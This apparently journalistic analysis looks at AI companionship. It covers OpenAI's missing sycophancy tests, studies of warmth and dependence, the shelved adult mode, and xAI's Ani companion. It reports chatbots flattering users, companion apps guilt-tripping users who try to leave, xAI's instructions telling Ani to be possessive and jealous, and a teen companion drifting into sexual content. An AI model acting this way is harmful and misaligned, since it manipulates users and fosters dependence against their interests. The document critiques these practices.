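OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. A researcher had identified the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own published Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no routine way to check whether new models followed it. Georgetown Law points to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. More time might have made little difference, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run.

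The A/B test was also badly suited to finding rare harms. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part, but with 100,000 in each group, it could be confident that a rise from 50% to 51% in the share returning daily was real. Suppose, though, that a serious problem affected 0.15% of users and the new version made it a fifth more common. Even if OpenAI had been counting such cases, which it wasn't, it would have found about 180 instead of 150, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, the same increase would affect another 150,000 people.

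In its explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

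OpenAI has since kept part of the promise by publishing scores for emotional reliance. But its release of GPT-5.6 Sol despite the worse self-harm score looks uncomfortably similar to the HH decision, because it again gave more weight to trials with users than to a warning from another test. This time the trials were better evidence than a high approval rating, since the company was at least looking for the harm in question.

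### What OpenAI and MIT learned about heavy users

OpenAI already had evidence about emotional attachment when it released HH. Its first study of the subject followed the 2024 launch of a more human-sounding voice mode, after outside testers told the voice that they would miss it. The study was done with the MIT Media Lab and produced two papers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole project. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its month-long trial in more detail and is dated a month before HH's release.

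One part of the project studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional content, without reading the conversations. They also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from exceptionally heavy users of voice mode and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Most of the heavy users showed little sign of emotional use, but a few had emotional content in more than half their conversations. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

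For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each participant got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups. Only 981 people finished, about 109 per group. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the user.

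On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, and holidays or the season might explain both. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did worse on all four measures: loneliness, socialising, dependence on the chatbot and self-reported problematic use.

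The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat. The link between heavy use and bad outcomes is therefore only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. People who began the month with less social contact tended to use ChatGPT more, so some of the causation may run the other way. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but that wouldn't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer friends and talk more to a chatbot, even if the chatbot did no harm.

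The correlation was also modest, as time spent with ChatGPT explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people's social contact changed. Average use was just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone like Abbey, who talked to her chatbot for eight hours or more. A better test of whether heavy use does harm would assign people at random to chat for, say, five minutes or an hour.

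The comparison between versions is better evidence of cause. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Among people who used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time, both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable users of text. The apparent benefits are also uncertain, because comparing people with similar use can mislead when the voice affects how long they talk. The trial still gave OpenAI good reason to monitor its heaviest users, but much less reason to think that a friendly voice would harm everyone.

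### A safer model and its critics

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to the Times, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

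Many of GPT-4o's admirers found the new model cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's removal within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose users could choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

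When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in October would be 800,000 people. Some users tried to build their own versions before the retirement on 13 February, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The model remained available to software developers through OpenAI's API.

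Whether OpenAI undid a safety improvement by making its newer models warmer depends on whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic. Some evidence suggests that it can. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people read advice about a quarrel that either took their side or didn't, in a friendly or a machine-like style. Advice that took their side made them surer that they were right, but the friendly style had no such effect. A chatbot that says "I'm here for you" and then disagrees may therefore do little damage to someone's judgement, though it could still make them more attached to it.

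### "Code Orange"

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. For a product with hundreds of millions of daily users, that meant at least ten million more people.

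The memo is important because Turley linked disappointing use to a model that OpenAI had made safer, though the memo as reported doesn't propose a companion. A team with about ten weeks to raise daily use would have an obvious reason to make ChatGPT warmer again. OpenAI did so in November, but it had already heard complaints about GPT-5's coldness in August, so it might have made the change without the memo. In mid-October Altman had also said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and announced more personality options, as well as erotica for adults.

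On 1 December Altman declared a "Code Red", according to a report by The Information summarised in Fortune (2025). Competition from Google and others was intensifying, and he wanted to put more resources into improving ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects, including advertising. The priorities included personalisation, speed and reliability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Of these, only personalisation has much to do with companionship.

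### Do return visits show that a product is useful?

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether people return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Return visits are a reasonable measure of a product's success. People rarely keep using a tool that wastes their time, and their behaviour can reveal what they value more accurately than their answers to a survey. A company that ignored return visits might build something that impressed its own engineers but few other people. Daily active users is also a safer target than time spent, because someone who chats for fifteen hours counts the same as someone who asks one question.

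But people also return because they are lonely, enjoy praise or have formed a habit. OpenAI's argument works only if usefulness accounts for most of the difference in return rates between two versions of a model. Three sets of experiments suggest that other causes can be strong enough to mislead a company.

The first concerns flattery. In another experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher than the other participants did, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, so if advice is meant to improve people's judgement, they were more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave worse advice.

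The effect may be smaller in real products. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have been avoiding a scolding rather than seeking flattery. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. A version of the paper published in Science in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion about their willingness to make amends.

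Warmth can also increase people's attachment to a chatbot without making it more useful. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

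At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful. But people who used the warm versions scored about 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

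An A/B test lasting only a few days would have measured the warm versions when people liked them most. It would also have favoured moderate warmth, because people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the version people liked best, so a company that followed its users' preferences would probably make its assistant warmer. The trial doesn't show that warm models bring people back more often, since participants had agreed to talk every weekday. It also didn't find that warm models harmed the average person.

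The clearest evidence that people can keep chatting without enjoying it comes from companion apps. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with characters on six apps and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

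These figures don't prove that the companies designed the replies to keep people talking. Users write many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model can learn clinginess from fiction in its training data. But Flourish shows that an app can let people leave without an argument.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. Other tactics, such as pretending to grab the user by the arm, provoked angry replies that also counted as engagement. Of the people whose later messages the researchers examined, three quarters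 had repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute or so is a small imposition, and the experiment didn't measure whether people came back the next day. In a separate survey, people who saw the pushier replies were more inclined to stop using the app, which should discourage a company from using those replies. But the promise of "one more thing" didn't have that effect, even though it had kept people longest. A company that compared versions by messages sent would choose it, and probably wouldn't lose customers over it.

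OpenAI's claim is therefore partly right. Return visits show that people want something from ChatGPT, but not whether what they want is help. OpenAI could learn more by comparing versions over a month instead of a few days, then asking users whether the advice had worked. It could also check whether a rise in use came mainly from people who were already its heaviest users. If people returned to HH because it was more useful, a version with the same abilities but less praise should have kept that advantage. There is no public sign that OpenAI tested this before the release.

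## Deliberate entry and retreat: OpenAI's adult mode

ChatGPT became more like a companion partly because OpenAI kept choosing versions that users liked. Adult mode was a more deliberate step. OpenAI's chief executive announced it publicly, and the company spent five months trying to build it before giving up. Five years earlier, OpenAI staff had argued over a similar question about sexual content, and the company had prohibited erotica.

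### The Replika dispute and the 2021 ban

In 2020 Replika ran its companions on OpenAI's technology. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told The New York Times that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. The app grew quickly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings.

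Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. They debated this in memos and on Slack.

OpenAI faced a second crisis in the spring of 2021, when players of another customer's text-based role-playing game were generating sexual stories, some of which involved children or violent abductions. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, writes in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next that the AI sometimes introduced these scenes itself. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler says the main problem was users' intense attachment to chatbots, rather than erotica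 itself.

The Times links the ban to Replika and Adler to the game, and both probably contributed. OpenAI didn't necessarily force Replika to leave, since a Replika employee said the company left partly because of cost and lack of control over the model.

The dispute shows that OpenAI knew about the danger of emotional dependence long before it planned adult mode. It is weaker evidence of how the company behaves when caution is expensive, because OpenAI had no consumer chatbot in 2021 and the ban lost it only some developers' business.

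### Altman's announcement

OpenAI softened its position on sexual content in stages. In May 2024, it wrote in draft rules for model behaviour that it was exploring whether to allow explicit material in age-appropriate contexts. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that OpenAI wanted people to discuss whether a blanket ban on erotic writing and nudity made sense. She ruled out deepfakes and said the company wasn't trying to create AI pornography (Michigan Public, 2024). The February 2025 Model Spec went further and permitted written erotica in some contexts.

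In August 2025, a few weeks after xAI launched Ani, an interviewer asked Altman for an example of a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He replied that OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth or revenue" that would conflict with its aims, and said that it hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. The Information recalled this exchange when Altman announced erotica two months later. Erotic text is not an avatar, so he hadn't strictly contradicted himself, but he had clearly understood that sexual features could bring growth and had presented OpenAI's restraint as a virtue.

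Altman announced on X on 14 October that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others (quoted by 404 Media). He said the company now had new tools and could relax most of the restrictions. In December it would also allow "erotica for verified adults", on the principle of treating adults like adults.

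The next day he defended the plan by comparing it to how society treats R-rated films, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he also said adults' freedom to use AI as they wish was an important part of the company's mission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Wall Street Journal later found that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. So money was probably one of his reasons, though he may also have believed that adults should have this freedom.

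The comparison with films is partly fair, since adults can buy erotic novels and most come to no harm. But a film doesn't answer its viewer or remember what the viewer said last week, and Adler's worry in 2021 was attachment. OpenAI could have allowed sex scenes in fiction while refusing to let ChatGPT play the user's lover. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, a spokeswoman described the planned material as "smut rather than pornography". That description suggests fiction, but OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations, which can easily become a relationship.

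Altman announced the change before OpenAI had shown that it was safe. The company published figures on users' mental health about two weeks later, but Adler pointed out that it gave no earlier figures to compare them with, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anything had improved. OpenAI also hadn't yet introduced age prediction. It had introduced a council on well-being and AI only hours before Altman's post, and after the post it told the Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users. The post also surprised many of Altman's own staff.

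### From two delays to an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dataconomy. On 20 January the company began introducing age prediction, which it needed for the launch.

OpenAI also briefed the well-being council that month. All eight members opposed the plan, according to Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead regardless of the members' views.

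In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on other products first. It also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but said adult mode was still coming. Tangermann reported in mid-March that the company hoped to launch in about a month. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed the project was on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment, and said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

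OpenAI discussed scrapping adult mode (Business Today, 2026) but put it on hold instead. In September, A Crítica still described it as postponed rather than cancelled. As of December 2026, OpenAI has not announced a launch date or said publicly what research findings would persuade it to go ahead.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed adult mode and raised concerns about child exploitation, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she told the Journal was "absolutely false". Landymore reported for Futurism that OpenAI denied any link between her departure and the concerns she had raised. According to TechSpot, the company also said she had made valuable contributions.

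The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because many employees object to something in the months before they leave a company, and Beiermeister's job was to raise objections to products. Her denial doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, since the company could have believed a false complaint and dismissed her for that reason alone. Records of its internal investigation, or testimony under oath, could show whether her views on adult mode influenced the decision.

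### Dependence and illegal content

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's reasons comes from the Journal and the Financial Times, which relied heavily on anonymous sources. Many other outlets have repeated their findings without confirming them independently.

OpenAI cited emotional dependence as its safety concern when it put the hold in place. Its staff had also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users neglecting real relationships. These fears are plausible, especially for people who are already isolated, but OpenAI was right that the evidence is thin. In the month-long British trial, for example, warmer chatbots made people more interested in AI companionship without measurably harming the average person, and the trial didn't test erotica.

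OpenAI's response to this concern changed quickly. In mid-March it planned to train the model to discourage exclusive attachment and encourage real-life relationships, and to study the long-term effects itself, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. By the end of the month it wanted the research done before it decided whether to launch. No new findings about dependence seem to have appeared in between, so fear of dependence doesn't explain the timing well.

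Illegal content was a more practical obstacle. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers found it hard to reverse this reliably. According to The Next Web, when they trained the models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. The company also struggled to block non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse material while allowing erotica.

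A filter can catch forbidden words fairly easily, but judging a conversation is much harder when the user gave a character's age forty messages ago, or when only the plot shows whether a character consents. OpenAI had good reason to expect this problem because it had seen the same kind in the role-playing game in 2021. But specialist services sell erotic chat despite these difficulties, which suggests that OpenAI could have launched something if it had been willing to accept more failures. The difficulty of filtering illegal content therefore explains the delays better than it explains the indefinite hold.

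### What the age-prediction errors measure

OpenAI's age-prediction software considers how old an account is, when its owner is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company applies the under-18 restrictions when it isn't confident of a user's age, and that adults can remove them by taking a selfie for an outside verification service. It gives no error rate, and the two published rates come from leaks.

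The Journal reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the system would classify about 12 million of them as adults.

The Financial Times reported an error rate of more than 10%, which Axios describes as a failure to predict users' ages. That rate could include adults the software misclassified as minors, or it could be a looser description of the same 12%, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

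An overall error rate is a poor measure of how well the software protects children. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as OpenAI reported in October 2025, 100 million minors would be one eighth of them. Software that classified everyone as an adult would miss every minor and still have an error rate of only 12.5%.

Suppose instead that the same version misclassified 12% of minors and 10% of all users. It would then treat about 9.7% of adults, or 68 million people, as minors. OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring greater confidence before it classified someone as an adult, but it would then ask even more adults for a selfie.

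The 12 million figure is not an estimate of how many minors would have used adult mode. Many wouldn't have looked for it, and the software may have improved. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its error rate was within the industry's standard range and that it was still working on accuracy. The number also depends on what "verified" meant. Under the plan OpenAI described to Nolan, a minor whom the software classified as an adult with high confidence could apparently have got in without proof of age.

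Requiring proof of age from everyone would have made the prediction errors matter much less. But many adults would be reluctant to send a selfie or identity document before an erotic conversation, so the requirement would also have reduced the number of customers.

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban had predicted the day after the announcement that parents wouldn't trust the age checks and would push their children towards other chatbots, Fortune reported. The checks' high miss rate strengthened his argument. Access by minors probably explains the retreat better than any other safety concern, because OpenAI could measure it, it affected a very large number of people and it threatened the rest of the business.

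### Staff, investors and "side quests"

Some employees doubted that erotica served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left over it and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family", according to Engadget. Staff dissent can hurt a company that depends on scarce researchers, and OpenAI was especially vulnerable because it was already losing senior people over its decision to favour ChatGPT over long-term research. Still, OpenAI had worked on adult mode for months despite internal objections, and the number of employees who opposed it is not public.

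Investors' objections fit the timing better. According to two of the Financial Times' anonymous sources, some investors asked why the company should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests these objections may have been decisive. OpenAI needed investors' money to keep operating, so investors had more power over it than the well-being council did.

Investors could also reasonably conclude that adult mode wasn't worth the risk. A million companion subscribers would bring in about $360 million a year, while a scandal that drove away 1% of OpenAI's business would cost about $500 million at its late-2026 revenue. Such a scandal was far from certain, and adult mode might have attracted more than a million subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that investors saw a poor balance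 of risk and reward.

The scandal over xAI's sexualised images is a plausible reason for the investors' alarm. OpenAI planned to allow only text, so its product couldn't have generated such images, but investors may have expected the public and regulators to treat all sexual AI products alike. The reports don't show how many investors mentioned the scandal or whether any threatened to withhold money.

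OpenAI also wanted to drop what it called "side quests" and concentrate on coding assistants and other productivity tools. In the same week, it announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator, and Disney abandoned a planned $1 billion investment. Since OpenAI gave up more than adult mode, the change of priorities was clearly real. But it explains the closure of Sora better than the retreat from adult mode, because generating video takes enormous amounts of computing power. An erotic text mode would have used far less, and would probably have mainly taken up the time of engineers and safety staff.

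### Did safety objections work, or did the product stop paying?

A reason OpenAI already knew about in October 2025 can't by itself explain why it changed its mind in March. The table shows what was new.

| Reported reason | What OpenAI knew by October 2025 | What changed by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Replika's users had shown the risk in 2020 | The council opposed the plan unanimously |
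| Access by minors | Critics raised it immediately | Tests showed a miss rate of about 12% |
| Illegal content | The role-playing game had produced it in 2021 | Engineers struggled to remove it |
| Staff dissent | Employees had disagreed about erotica since 2020 | A senior employee left over the plan |
| Investors' objections | No public record of any | Some investors thought the gain too small |
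| xAI's image scandal | It had not happened yet | Investors became more worried |
| Coding and business products | OpenAI already sold both | Executives cut other projects to focus on them |

The case that safety objections worked rests partly on the delays. If no one had objected, OpenAI might have launched adult mode in December, before it had tested age prediction or consulted the council. The objections gave the engineers time to find serious faults, and the company eventually cited one of the council's concerns as its public reason for stopping.

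But the council couldn't stop the launch by itself. OpenAI kept going for about two months after the council's unanimous warning in January, and in mid-March it still planned to launch within weeks, which suggests the warning hadn't persuaded the company.

The view that the product no longer made commercial sense explains more of the timing, since OpenAI was cutting other projects in the same week. This could be true even if demand hadn't fallen. Axios cites a Brigham Young University finding that about one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partnership. Expected revenue may have been as high in March as in October, but the expected cost of earning it had risen.

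Much of that extra cost came from safety problems. If minors got past the age check, OpenAI could face lawsuits and drive away parents and schools, and illegal scenes could cause a scandal. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and that same week it told investors that these suits were among the main risks to its business. The two explanations therefore overlap. Safety concerns probably helped to end adult mode mainly because investors and executives came to see them as business risks. If so, these concerns would offer less protection against a harmful product that was very profitable, or one whose harm was hard to trace to the company.

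OpenAI's reversal shows that a frontier lab can abandon a sexual product before launch, even after its chief executive has publicly promised it. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI has turned away from companionship in general. Altman's October post had also promised a ChatGPT that behaved more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, and OpenAI could drop erotica without reversing the warmer tone introduced in November.

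### Rivals that pulled in opposite directions

Competition from xAI gave OpenAI a reason to enter this market. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep its users while winning some from specialist services such as Replika. Turley's "Code Orange" message shows that the company was anxious about competitors and daily use that month, though it doesn't link erotica to either.

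Competition from Anthropic and Google gave OpenAI a reason to drop adult mode. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) cited ten current and former employees who said the company was moving resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT, a change she attributed to that competition. By March, OpenAI was focusing more on coding and business customers, and Futurism presented the end of adult mode as part of the company's response to rivals that were catching up.

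In the entry game described earlier, this competition makes launching a companion less attractive, because the launch takes engineers away from more valuable work and could put off business customers. A company under pressure may therefore add erotica or abandon it, depending on which customers it is most afraid of losing.

OpenAI has made no commitment that would prevent it from reviving adult mode. Its revenue reportedly stopped growing in autumn 2026, although the company disputes this. If business sales disappoint or a rival makes a lot of money from companions, executives will have a new reason to bring adult mode back.

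## Corporate culture and risk tolerance: xAI and Meta

OpenAI dropped adult mode after staff, advisers and investors objected. Employees at xAI and Meta also objected to what their companies were building, but both companies released companions anyway. A reckless corporate culture can explain this difference only if there is evidence of it besides the launches themselves. Culture here therefore means four things that outsiders can observe separately from a launch: whom a company hires, what it measures, who can stop a release, and what happens when employees object.

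Culture differs from incentives and from risk tolerance. Incentives are what a company stands to gain or lose, and risk tolerance is how much expected harm, legal cost or reputational damage its leaders accept for a given gain. Suppose a companion would bring in 2 units of profit but carries a 10% chance of a scandal costing 15. The expected cost is 1.5, so a company that weighs gains and losses equally will launch. A more cautious company, which counts every unit of loss as one and a half, puts the cost at 2.25 and stays out. But its chief executive may think the chance of a scandal is only 2% if the safety staff are too few to investigate or can't reach him. He then puts the cost at 0.45 and launches too.

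Bold and cautious companies have the same incentives to launch. A bold company launches because its leaders accept the risk, but a cautious one may do so because nobody told its leaders how large the risk was. The best way to distinguish these cases is by evidence of what the leaders knew.

### xAI's turn towards sexual material

In February 2026, The Washington Post published the fullest account of xAI's decisions. Its reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of them anonymously. Musk and both companies did not respond to detailed questions.

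In spring 2025, xAI gave its human data team, which helps shape Grok's replies, a waiver warning that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post has a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver alone doesn't prove that xAI was planning an erotic product, because people who review chatbot conversations will inevitably see unpleasant material, but human resources also told the team in a note to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material.

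Training changed as well. Three people said xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. Two said the company had dropped this practice by summer 2025, and an employee who worked on audio said the team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations. Business Insider separately reported that some xAI workers had come across sexual material, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

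Musk left his government job in May 2025 and then spent so much time at xAI that he sometimes slept at the office. Two people said he promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. Someone who asks Grok one question a day and spends 30 seconds reading the answer adds 30 to the daily total, while someone who spends two hours with a companion adds 7,200, as much as 240 people asking one quick question each. A team that wanted to raise this number would have good reason to build companions, though it isn't known whether anyone's pay or promotion depended on the metric.

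xAI launched Ani within weeks of Musk's return. The waiver went out before he had formally left government, however, so the change of direction seems to have begun before he was at xAI full time.

### What xAI told Ani to do

The strongest evidence of xAI's intentions is the text of Ani's instructions, which the Post found in source code from Grok's website and verified. xAI told the character to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "possessive of the user", and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It told another companion to leave users "wanting more right now", and a third to revive a flagging conversation with a question or a story. Users or the training data might have caused the clingy replies that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, but xAI asked for such replies in its written instructions.

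The experience of Carlos, a user whom Conger interviewed, closely fits these instructions. He had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he said he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, the character swore at him and expressed jealousy. Carlos had asked for the romance to stop, unlike users who want drama, for whom a jealous character may be harmless fun.

Other users were happy. Vivian, who talked daily to Valentine, xAI's male companion, said she felt more creative and had gone back to writing poetry. Musk predicted in August 2025 that companions would increase the birth rate. Companions might give some shy people confidence, but one that acts possessive seems unlikely to encourage anyone to find a human partner.

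Musk reportedly supervised Ani's creation himself. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a brief Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that xAI required female employees to supply their faces and voices as training data. Some worried about how the company would use the recordings, but xAI told them taking part was a condition of the job. A summary in another language is weak evidence for the details, though the story fits other accounts of how xAI treated objections.

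### Grok in the hands of a teenager

Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It covered the app, the website and Grok's account on X, with both free and paid plans. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the website never asked for an age, so a child could go straight to the adult companions. The app did ask, and it offered teenagers who answered truthfully only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to reply in the adult characters' voices and to produce explicit sexual content.

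The companions also had features borrowed from mobile games. Users who kept up a "streak" of conversations could unlock clothes for a character, and those who spent more time with it or did things it "liked" rose to a higher relationship level. The app sent notifications inviting people to resume conversations, including sexual ones. A jealous tone can come from a model's training data, but people at xAI must have designed these features and chosen to release them.

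Common Sense Media rated both Grok and ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, but the two differed greatly in how they handled romantic or sexual role-play. ChatGPT refused every direct request for it, while the one companion xAI had made for teenagers could end up taking part. The Grok assessment relies mostly on examples, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. But the testers avoided sophisticated tricks, so an ordinary teenager could have had the same conversations.

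### Who could stop a release at xAI

Two people told the Post that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. This team worked on dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about companions. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. In early December 2025, just before the company's worst scandal, three of them announced that they were leaving, though possibly for unrelated reasons.

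According to two people, X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a newly generated picture. The teams also had trouble finding out which group at xAI to contact, which made it harder for their warnings to stop a release.

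In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Field (2026) quotes two anonymous former employees. One said that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters, and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He also said that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the product and that, for a long time, nobody reviewed them. He believed Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

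Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a safety presentation, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026). He had warned his supervisors that Grok discriminated between racial groups and might help people make bombs or biological weapons. But Kim blames the co-founder Jimmy Ba, who he claims told him, "AI will kill us all anyway," and ignored Musk's safety directives.

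If Kim is right, Musk wanted more caution than his managers delivered, and the company's culture was more to blame than his own risk tolerance. These are one side's allegations, and they don't concern companions. It is also hard to see how Musk could have missed what the company was releasing if he was in the group chat where staff made the decisions.

### The image scandal

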